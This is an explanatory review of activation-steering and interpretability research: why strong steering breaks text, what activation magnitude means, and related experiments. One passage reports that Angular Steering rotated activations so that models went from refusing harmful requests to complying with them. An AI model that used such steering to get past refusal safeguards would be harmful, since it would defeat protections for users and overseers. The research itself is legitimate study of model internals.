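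### From fixed probabilities to repeated words

To see which tokens take over, Taimeskhanov and colleagues recorded the ten most likely next tokens at a coefficient of 200. For medicine, the tokens included "cardiovascular" and "diagnostic"; for mathematics, "algebra" and "Pythagorean"; and for sycophancy, "you" and "brilliant". The list for lying included both "thieves" and "truth", which suggests that this vector points towards the subject of honesty as much as dishonesty. When a tokenizer splits words, the lists contain fragments, such as "happ" for "happiness".

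Ordinary text doesn't constantly repeat itself because each word changes the probabilities for the next. "Bridge" is likely after "Golden Gate" but unlikely after "Golden Gate Bridge". As steering strength grows without bound, the word just written stops affecting what follows, so the model chooses every word from the same probability distribution.

Suppose the list is "happiness" at 60%, "joy" at 20%, and "laughter" and "feeling" at 10% each. A model that always picks the most likely token would write "happiness" forever. A model that samples would mix the four words, and 42% of its tokens would repeat the previous one. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, that share would rise to about 75%.

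If the probabilities were instead spread over thousands of tokens, the result would be varied nonsense. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports both outcomes. Some small models wrote "contentment contentment", while others became incoherent and often slipped into other languages. Perplexity can miss repetition because repeated words are easy to predict. In the same paper, when the steering strength of an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters rose tenfold, the perplexity of its output under a separate model fell from 60.5 to 19.6.

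Fixed probabilities would also make answers longer, because the marker that ends an answer is itself a token. If it had a 0.02% chance at every position, the average answer would run to 5,000 tokens. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering towards compassion with a fixed coefficient lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at coefficients of 4 and above. Steering towards honesty left the length stable, but at higher coefficients the text became less natural to the unsteered model. Compassionate answers could also be longer because they contain more content, so added length is weaker evidence of breakdown than repetition is.

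### Turning and lengthening

The limit describes the end of the process, but the text in Llama had almost always broken down once the Eiffel Tower coefficient passed 20. To see how far that is from the limit, it helps to split the push into two effects. Adding a vector turns the activation towards v and also changes its length. The table shows both for an activation of length 15 and a push at right angles to it:

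| Coefficient | Relative strength | Turn | New length | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 0.5 | 27° | 16.8 | 0.45 |
| 15 | 1 | 45° | 21.2 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 53° | 25 | 0.80 |
| 47.7 | 3.2 | 73° | 50 | 0.95 |
| 477 | 32 | 88° | 477 | Nearly 1 |

Increasing the steering strength can lengthen the activation without limit but can never turn it more than 90°. The first 7.5 units of strength turn it by 27° and barely lengthen it. Going from 47.7 to 477 units turns it by only another 16° but makes it almost ten times longer.

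At a steering strength of 20, the original activation is three-quarters as long as the steering vector added to it, so the prompt still contributes to the activation when the text breaks down. The later layers must be processing the combination badly. The cause could be the change in the activation's direction or the increase in its length, and ordinary addition always changes both.

### Is the turn or the length to blame?

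In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated the two effects in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They made contrastive vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, and steered every token position at a layer three-quarters of the way through each network. They set a target cosine between the steered activation and the steering direction instead of using a coefficient.

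They reached this target in two ways. One method rotates the activation and keeps its length the same. The other adds a vector, choosing a separate coefficient for each token so that the result points in exactly the same direction as the rotated one:

α = r(t√(1 − c²)/√(1 − t²) − c)

Here r is the activation's length, c is its cosine with the steering direction before steering, and t is the target cosine. For an activation of length 15 at right angles to the steering direction, a target of 0.7 requires a coefficient of 14.7, which increases the length to 21.

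The two methods performed similarly at low targets, but at high targets rotation at a fixed length often raised perplexity much more and lowered MMLU accuracy more. This is surprising, because a common argument for rotation is that preserving the length protects the model.

The team then rotated activations to each target and multiplied their length by a fixed factor. The figures below are average perplexities on Wikipedia text, as multiples of the unsteered model's perplexity:

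| Target cosine | Turn from a right angle | Length × 0.9 | Length unchanged | Length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 17° | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 30° | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 44° | 262.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

At a target of 0.7, making the activation 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of 1.8 and did better than the other lengths in all 70 comparisons. This was the largest increase tested, so a longer activation might have done better.

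In Aparin and Gaintseva's results, the angle seems to affect stability much more than the length does, although they conclude that the angle controls the intended effect and the length controls stability. With the length unchanged, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.7 multiplied perplexity by 19 and weakened the intended effect, cutting the average gain on the steered tasks from 6.7 percentage points to 3.5. Even with the extra length, perplexity at 0.7 was over 80 times normal.

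The steep rise fits the Eiffel Tower results fairly well. The best coefficients there, 7.5 to 9.5, correspond to cosines of about 0.45 to 0.53, and a coefficient of 20 corresponds to 0.8. The two experiments used different layers and kinds of vector, so the match may be partly coincidence.

The largest model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, degraded most. When steering left the length of its activations unchanged, its perplexity rose to 453 times normal at a target of 0.7, three times the average. Braun and colleagues found that larger models' summaries degraded less, but they compared models at equal steering coefficients, which may turn a larger model's activations less.

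### Why would a longer activation help?

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strongly steered activation of fixed length has less capacity for information other than the concept. This is hard to accept as it stands, because lengthening an activation without changing its direction scales the concept and everything else by the same factor. The next attention block receives a normalized copy, so its input doesn't change.

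However, the length does affect how the activation compares in size with what later layers add. In the earlier example, the activation has length 15 and is at right angles to the steering direction. Turning it to a cosine of 0.7 with that direction, while keeping its length fixed, shrinks its original content to 10.7. Making the result 20% longer brings the original content back to 12.9, while adding the steering vector instead of turning the activation leaves it at 15. If later layers add vectors of about the same size in each case, more of the original content should survive to the end of the network when the activation is longer.

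Another of their tests shows that this original content matters. They kept the length and the cosine fixed, but turned the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians (about 11°) in an unrelated direction. Perplexity rose by about 22%, even though the steering was no stronger.

When the team used one fixed coefficient for all tokens, restoring each activation's original length afterwards made little difference, which doesn't fit a simple rule about length. The first token of the prompt may be the reason. Its activation has an unusual length in Llama and Qwen models and can be far longer than the others. This token acts as an attention sink, meaning that it receives much of the attention whatever the text is about. Adding a fixed vector would hardly turn a very long activation, whereas rotation to a target cosine turns it as far as any other. This could also explain why rotating every token by the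 same angle did more damage than adding a fixed vector and restoring the length, although both methods preserve length. Leaving the first token unsteered would test this explanation.

### A full circle of rotation

The results of *Angular Steering* seem to contradict this. The method rotated activations through a full circle in steps of 10°, and benchmark accuracy stayed largely intact in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. As intended, the models went from refusing harmful requests to complying with them and back.

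The angles measure different things, though. *Angular Steering* rotates only the part of the activation that lies in a fixed plane, defined by the refusal direction and the main way that direction varies between layers. Suppose an activation has length 15 and the part in the plane has length 3. Rotating that part by 180° turns the whole activation by only 23°. The part outside the plane keeps its direction and size, whereas the fixed-length rotation of Aparin and Gaintseva shrinks it. *Angular Steering* rotates the normalized copies that attention and MLP blocks read, so it doesn't directly overwrite the residual stream.

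The benchmark results came from an adaptive version of the method, which rotates an activation only if it already points towards refusal. Activations on harmless prompts tend to point the other way, so the method may have left many activations on the benchmark questions unchanged. Each benchmark also had 100 questions. At an accuracy of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points, so a moderate loss in accuracy could go undetected.

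Without the adaptive rule, the models with 7 to 14 billion parameters stayed coherent at all rotation angles, but two 3-billion-parameter models, a Llama and a Qwen, often did not. Given English prompts, the Llama model produced refusal phrases in various languages and the Qwen model produced them mainly in Chinese. Even with the adaptive rule, the small Qwen model lost accuracy between 160° and 280°, which the paper attributes to other features that share the plane. The results show that a large rotation in a small plane can be safe, but not that a model can tolerate a large rotation of the whole activation.

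### Activations unlike any in training

A more general explanation is that strong steering produces activations unlike any the later layers received in training. Those layers learned to process activations from real text, so there is no reason to expect sensible output from other activations. This could explain why the text breaks down even when the prompt still makes up much of the activation.

There is some indirect evidence for this explanation. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that coherence in Qwen 2.5 7B broke down earlier and more steeply when steering amplified a trait than when it suppressed one. Suppression moves the model towards neutral answers, which are common in its training data, while amplification moves it towards extreme versions of the trait, which are rare. The limit result can't explain this difference, since it applies equally to positive and negative coefficients.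 The paper also found that losses of knowledge and fluency did not predict the collapse, so it might not be foreseeable from benchmark scores.

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the strength for each input according to how far its activation lies within the normal range. They report accurate steering and coherent text without collapse. But keeping activations within that range also limits the steering strength, so the improvement could come from weaker steering.

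*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. The method trains a second network to model ordinary activations, then uses it to keep steered activations close to them. This helped most at relative coefficients of 1 and above, as the explanation predicts. But the correction may also undo part of the steering, so a cleaner test would compare corrected and uncorrected activations with the same cosine to the steering direction.

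### Features that cause repetition

Strong steering might also activate features that make a model repeat itself. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*. They gave each model text such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack" and found the layers that contributed most to predicting another "Jack" rather than "Jackson". They then steered with each feature in those layers and kept the ones that made answers repetitive.

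Next, they activated all the selected features in a layer and compared the effect with that of an equal number of random features. A higher score means more repeated words, and these results are for questions that ask for lists:

| Model and layer | Unsteered | Random features activated | Repetition features activated | Repetition features deactivated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
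| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

The rise in repetition after activation is partly to be expected, because Yao and colleagues chose features that had this effect. The fall after deactivation is better evidence that the features contribute to ordinary repetition. Deactivation made little difference on simple factual questions, where the models repeated themselves less to begin with.

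The most consistently identified features respond to names, times and mathematics, so their role is uncertain. Some may control repetition in general, while others may just make a few words so likely that the model keeps writing them. The Eiffel Tower feature also responds to a name and causes repetition when steered hard, but that does not make it a repetition feature.

The experiment gives direct evidence about repetition but not about extreme steering, because Yao and colleagues used a coefficient of 2 to avoid a general collapse of the model. To connect the two, an experimenter could steer Llama with the tower feature at a coefficient of 20, check whether the repetition features become active, and then switch them off. If the model stopped repeating "E" and produced varied nonsense instead, the repetition features would explain the repetition but not the loss of meaning. As the coefficient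 grows without limit, the repetition features shouldn't be necessary, since fixed probabilities are enough to cause repetition.

### Features that suppress the concept

The Eiffel Tower researchers suggested that a model may have features that suppress a concept. Overcoming them would require stronger steering, which would do more damage to the rest of the activation. This remains a conjecture, because the researchers did not identify any such features. Even if the features exist, they would explain why a concept needs strong steering, not why strong steering ruins the text.

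## Does the size of a naturally occurring activation carry meaning?

Activations lie at different distances along a direction even without steering. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, is weakly active on some ordinary texts and strongly active on others. What we can learn from a stronger clamp depends partly on what those differences mean. They may mean nothing, in which case a high clamp only pushes harder in a meaningful direction.

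### Five readings of magnitude

For an autoencoder feature, the magnitude is the activation f(h). For a steering vector v of length 1, it is h·v, the distance that the activation h lies along v. There are at least five ways to read this number, and each predicts something different:

| Magnitude as | In ordinary text, the value should | As the clamp rises, the output should |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the concept is present | Be low when the text is ambiguous, and stop rising once it is clear | Go from hints to plain statements, then level off |
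| Degree or intensity | Rise with the amount of a property, even when the property is plainly there | Show more of the same property |
| Closeness to a central example | Be low for related things and high for typical cases | Move from related things to the typical case |
| Weight against other features | Be low for a passing mention and high for the main subject | Give the concept a growing share of the text |
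| A different concept at each level | Sort texts into separate subjects | Pass through those subjects in the same order on every prompt |

A passage about Alcatraz, the former prison island near the bridge, helps to separate two of these interpretations. The text is clearly about Alcatraz, so the bridge feature should be inactive if magnitude is confidence. It should be weakly active if magnitude is closeness, because Alcatraz is another San Francisco landmark. The test isn't perfect, since a passage about Alcatraz also makes the bridge more likely to come up soon.

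Interpreting magnitude as weight is partly correct by arithmetic, because an activation is a sum of vectors, and a larger value along one direction takes up a larger share of the total after normalization. The useful question is whether magnitude carries any meaning beyond this.

The prediction that different activation levels carry different concepts is also hard to test by clamping. As the clamping strength grows, the output can move through a sequence of subjects even when every token's score changes linearly, because the highest-scoring token can change. Such a sequence would therefore be weak evidence that each level has its own concept.

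### Strong and weak activations of the bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues checked how well the label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits the text at each level of activation. They drew roughly 1,000 activations of the feature from the autoencoder's training data, leaving out zeros, and asked Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model from 2024, to score each one:

| Score | Fit between the label and the text |
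|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | Only vaguely related, or related to a part of the passage away from the active token |
| 2 | Loosely related to the active token, or related to the text near it |
| 3 | Clearly identifies the active text |

Nearly all the strong activations were on references to the bridge, and Claude 3 Opus rated them highly consistent with the label. The scores fell as the activations weakened, with weaker ones occurring on references to other tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments. Scores also fell with activation strength for features about brain science, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. The team chose all four features because they were easy to interpret, so a typical feature's activations may well match its label less closely.

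They list several possible causes for the decline:

- The model may use the size of the activation to represent confidence.
- The feature may respond most to central examples and weakly to related ideas.
- The autoencoder may not separate features as cleanly as it should.
- Features whose directions are not at right angles may interfere with one another.
- The label may be slightly wrong, in a way that shows mainly at low activations.

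Only the first two explanations imply that an activation's size carries meaning. The other three could account for the same decline even if the model made no use of the difference between weak and strong activations.

Interference is a serious possibility for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because the dictionary also has features with similar directions for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a nearby park. Suppose a text about Alcatraz gives the model's activation vector a component of 10 along the Alcatraz direction. If the direction that the encoder uses to detect the bridge has a cosine of 0.3 with the Alcatraz direction, the encoder computes a value of 3. If it then subtracts a constant of 2, the bridge feature gets an activation of 1, although the vector contains nothing specific to the bridge. A graph of feature activations would show a low value for a nearby landmark, as the closeness reading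 predicts.

The scores also cover only text on which the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure how reliably a feature activates on text that fits its label. Testing the confidence reading requires that information, because that reading predicts low or zero values for passages that refer to the bridge ambiguously.

### Do the weak activations matter?

The main published criticism is that the Golden Gate Bridge feature's name describes only its rare, strong activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that text at the median activation is rated irrelevant to the bridge, and estimates by eye from Anthropic's graph that the name fits less than 10% of activations.

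How much this matters depends on the use. A clamp at ten times the maximum relies only on the extreme end of the range. But a developer who shut a model down whenever its code-error feature became active would also shut it down on many texts without errors. A higher threshold would prevent some of those mistaken shutdowns but miss some real errors.

Templeton and colleagues were less concerned because they didn't expect very weak activations to mean much. They had found that rounding small values to zero could make features more specific without substantially increasing the autoencoder's error. They also argued that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. A count of activations doesn't reflect this, because a value of 1 counts as much as a value of 8, although the larger value adds a vector eight times as long.

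A reply posted under the criticism proposes weighting each activation by its size. Suppose a feature has 90 activations of 1 and 10 activations of 8, and its name fits only the strong ones. The name then fits 10% of activations by count, 47% by total size (80 out of 170) and 88% by squared size (640 out of 730). Squared size is closer to how the autoencoder's training penalises reconstruction errors.

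According to the same reply, removing small activations harms a model's predictions, though less than removing large ones does. If so, later layers use the weak activations, and a name based on the strong ones doesn't describe that use.

The criticism is also a problem for the closeness reading, which can explain why weak activations occur on other monuments but not why the typical weak activation occurs on irrelevant text. The judge may have missed some resemblances, though. For example, the transit feature activates weakly on assembly instructions about which holes to put particular parts through. A judge might well call these instructions irrelevant to transit infrastructure, although both involve, in a sense, a way through something.

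### A dose that becomes dangerous

Emotions are a better test of whether activation size reflects degree than the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because a text is either about the bridge or not. In its 2026 work on emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used prompts in which a single number changes how alarming the situation is, such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", with X ranging from safe to dangerous doses. The team measured how far the activation lay along each emotion vector just before the model's answer.

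According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the "afraid" vector activated more strongly as the dose described in the prompt became life-threatening, while the "calm" vector activated less. The prompts' wording was almost identical, so the vectors can't have been responding only to emotional words. The experiment involved no steering, so it is some of the most direct evidence that the size of a naturally occurring activation can track the degree of something.

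However, a larger dose also makes it more certain that the user is in danger, so the activation would follow much the same curve if its size reflected confidence rather than the degree of danger. Testing doses that are all plainly dangerous but differ in severity would distinguish the two explanations. The activation should level off once the danger is certain if its size reflects confidence, but keep rising if it reflects degree.

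### The length of the whole vector is a different quantity

One result seems to suggest that magnitude carries no meaning at all. Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear probes to detect truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment in their seven models. They used four datasets and gave the probes three versions of each activation:

- the raw activation h;
- the normalized activation h/‖h‖;
- the length ‖h‖ alone.

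The probes on normalized activations were almost as accurate as those on raw activations, while the length-only probes stayed near chance. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that models represent these concepts mainly in the direction of the activation.

But "magnitude" here means the length of the whole activation, not its distance along the concept direction. If an activation has length r and its cosine with a concept direction of length 1 is c, it lies a distance of rc along that direction. Three invented activations show the difference:

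| Activation | Length r | Cosine c | Distance along the direction, rc |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| B | 15 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| C | 30 | 0.1 | 3 |

A length-only probe can't distinguish A from B, although B lies five times as far along the concept direction. A probe on normalized activations can, because normalizing preserves the cosine and removes only differences in length, such as the one between A and C. The experiment therefore shows that overall length carries little information about these concepts. It doesn't show whether a cosine of 0.5 means something different from a cosine of 0.1.

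Another limitation is that the labels divided texts into only two classes, such as positive and negative, so the probes could not show whether an enthusiastic review lies further along the sentiment direction than a mildly favourable one. Reviews with star ratings would allow that test.

The close match between raw and normalized probes is also less surprising in the Llama and Qwen models, where activations in the middle and later layers have fairly similar lengths. Dividing them all by nearly the same number barely changes what a linear probe can separate. Lengths vary much more in Gemma, so the match there is better evidence.

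### Different subjects along one neuron

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, argue that a single neuron, meaning one entry of a layer's activation vector, can represent several concepts at different levels of activation. In Llama 3.2 3B, they recorded each neuron's values on news stories from four classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Within a class, a neuron's values roughly followed a bell curve. In the neurons most active for a class, the curves for different classes had different centres and limited overlap.

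Neuron 1525, for example, responded to different kinds of technology stories at different activation levels. Near the middle of its range for these stories, it responded to plain technology news, such as a report on a powerful new chip. Near the top, the stories mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi. Near the bottom, they mixed it with sports or world news, such as a story about genetically altered marathon racers.

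To test whether these ranges affect the model, Haider and colleagues tried to erase one class while preserving the others. They took the 30% of neurons most active for the target class and set each one to zero, either on every text or only when its value fell within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for that class. The table gives the fall in classification accuracy, in percentage points, for news stories (AG-News) and encyclopedia articles in 14 classes (DBPedia-14). The unmodified model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 7.0.

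| Dataset | Values set to zero | Target class | Other classes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | All | 93.4 | 66.0 | 12.8 |
| AG-News | Only those in the range | 93.5 | 48.4 | 8.0 |
| DBPedia-14 | All | 99.2 | 91.2 | 12.2 |
| DBPedia-14 | Only those in the range | 98.6 | 66.3 | 7.9 |

Restricting the change to the range did less unintended harm, but the other classes still lost about half or more of their accuracy. They should have lost very little if they had occupied separate ranges. The ranges were better separated in a GPT-2 model fine-tuned for the task, where the other classes lost only 6.3 points on AG-News and 1.5 on DBPedia-14.

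Some of the improvement would probably occur even if the ranges had no special meaning, because setting fewer values to zero disturbs the model less. A fairer control would set the same number of values to zero outside the range.

The bell curves are weak evidence that each level represents a different concept. Many directions contribute to each entry of an activation vector, so the four class averages for that entry will usually differ and fall in some order, even if later layers don't treat each level as a separate concept. Haider and colleagues also found that restricting the change to a range caused less collateral damage with autoencoder features, which are closer to the directions used in steering, but that result needs the same control.

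### A network that stores position as magnitude

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) gives a much clearer example, from a non-transformer network called a gated recurrent unit (GRU). A GRU reads one token at a time and stores all its memory in a single vector. The networks read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeated them in order.

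The smallest networks seem to have learned what the researchers call onion representations. A token has the same direction wherever it appears in the sequence, and the size of its contribution gives its position. Suppose the scale is 1 for the first position, 0.1 for the second and 0.01 for the third. The network would store the sequence "b, a, b" as

1b + 0.1a + 0.01b = 0.1a + 1.01b

To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token with the largest contribution, "b", and removes 1b from the vector. That leaves 0.1a + 0.01b, so it outputs "a" next. Removing 0.1a leaves only 0.01b, so it outputs "b" again.

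In this scheme, the value along the direction for "b" encodes where "b" appears, so a larger value doesn't mean more of "b" or more confidence in it. Raising the value from 0.01 to 1 moves "b" from third place to first. A value of 1.01 means "b" is in both places, much as a digit's place in a decimal number determines what it stands for.

To test this explanation, the researchers tried to change one token in the stored sequence by editing the vector. For position j, they added the difference between the new and old tokens' directions, multiplied by a learned scale for that position:

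h′ = h + sⱼ(E(new) − E(old))

They compared this edit with two others, which assume that each position, or each pair of neighbouring positions, has its own set of directions. An edit succeeded if the network then produced the intended sequence:

| Size of the GRU's vector | Separate directions for each position | Separate directions for each pair | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
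| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the size-64 network, accuracy fell to 21% when the researchers stopped the scale from shrinking exponentially with position. This suggests that the network's accuracy depended largely on the scale.

A successful onion edit doesn't by itself prove that a network uses an onion representation, because the edit also worked in the largest networks, which have separate directions for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit can imitate the way those networks fill their directions one after another. The evidence is stronger for the smallest networks because the other edits failed almost completely there. Probes that decoded the whole sequence at once also failed on the size-64 network, while probes that fed each decoded token back in before decoding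 the next one succeeded.

The small networks probably use magnitude because their vectors have too few dimensions. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, too many for each to have a clearly separate direction in a vector of 64 numbers. Onion representations need only 30 directions.

Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they suspect similar codes could appear there, because a large language model has to represent an enormous number of features in a comparatively small residual stream. Normalization would not rule this out, since it rescales every layer of the onion equally, preserving their ratios. But a transformer has less need for this code, because it keeps a separate vector for every token and can look back at earlier ones. An onion is also hard to read out of order. The result shows that magnitude can select content, but it does not show that this happens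 in the models people steer.

### Can an unnatural value say anything about natural ones?

The onion also illustrates the main objection to using clamping as evidence about natural activations, which is that clamping can set values that never occur naturally. In the example, a value of 10 along the direction for "b" would stand for a position before the first, which no sequence has. The network would still produce output, but it would be weak evidence of how the network stores positions. Similarly, no ordinary text puts the bridge feature at ten times its maximum, so the model's behaviour there may reflect how later layers handle unfamiliar activations rather than familiar ones. The objection applies to much of the evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet.

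One argument against treating the effects of clamping as mere confusion is that they are too specific. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that is active on the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that add by calling another function. They clamped it to 5 times its maximum activation while asking the model what a short program would print. The program multiplied 1 by 2, but the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. The team had worked out what the feature meant from natural text alone. When they clamped it on text where it was inactive, they got the effect they would expect from that meaning.

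This is good evidence that the direction keeps its meaning beyond the natural range. It is much weaker evidence about magnitude, because a successful clamp at 5 doesn't show whether the model treats an activation at 0.3 times the maximum differently from one at 0.6 times the maximum.

Anthropic's emotion research compares natural and steered activations more directly. The team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between every pair of 64 activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, the kind used to rate chess players. They also measured how far the activations for each activity lay along the emotion vectors without steering. An activity's score had a correlation of 0.71 with natural activation along the "blissful" vector and −0.74 with natural activation along the "hostile" vector.

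They then steered the model on the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with the strength and sign of the natural relationship. The added vector was half as long as a typical activation, which probably moved the model further along a single emotion vector than ordinary text does. The close match therefore suggests that behaviour beyond the natural range is related to natural coding.

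But the match comes from comparing different vectors at one strength, so it doesn't show what happens as the strength along one vector changes. Much of the match could also come from a simple division between pleasant and unpleasant emotions.

Clamping a feature to a high multiple of its maximum may also be less unnatural than it sounds. If a strong clamp makes up for companion features that stay inactive, the activation may still be within its natural range along the direction those features share. But this explanation is a conjecture, and either way the activation would be far outside its natural range along the direction specific to the clamped feature.

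The best evidence that the size of a natural activation matters comes from interventions that stay within the natural range, because they require no extrapolation. For example, Lu and colleagues limited how far activations could move away from the Assistant persona, which greatly reduced harmful answers. Natural differences along that direction therefore affect behaviour, but the result doesn't show how to interpret their magnitude. A weaker persona could mean less confidence about who is speaking, a less typical Assistant or a stronger competing character.

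The same approach could test these interpretations on a single feature. An experimenter could take passages about Alcatraz on which a bridge feature is weakly active, and set the feature first to zero and then to its usual values on passages about the bridge. If setting it to zero changes none of the next-token probabilities, the weak activation was probably interference. If raising it makes the model continue as though Alcatraz were the bridge, that would support the closeness interpretation. If the model keeps Alcatraz as the subject but mentions the bridge more often, that would support the weight interpretation.
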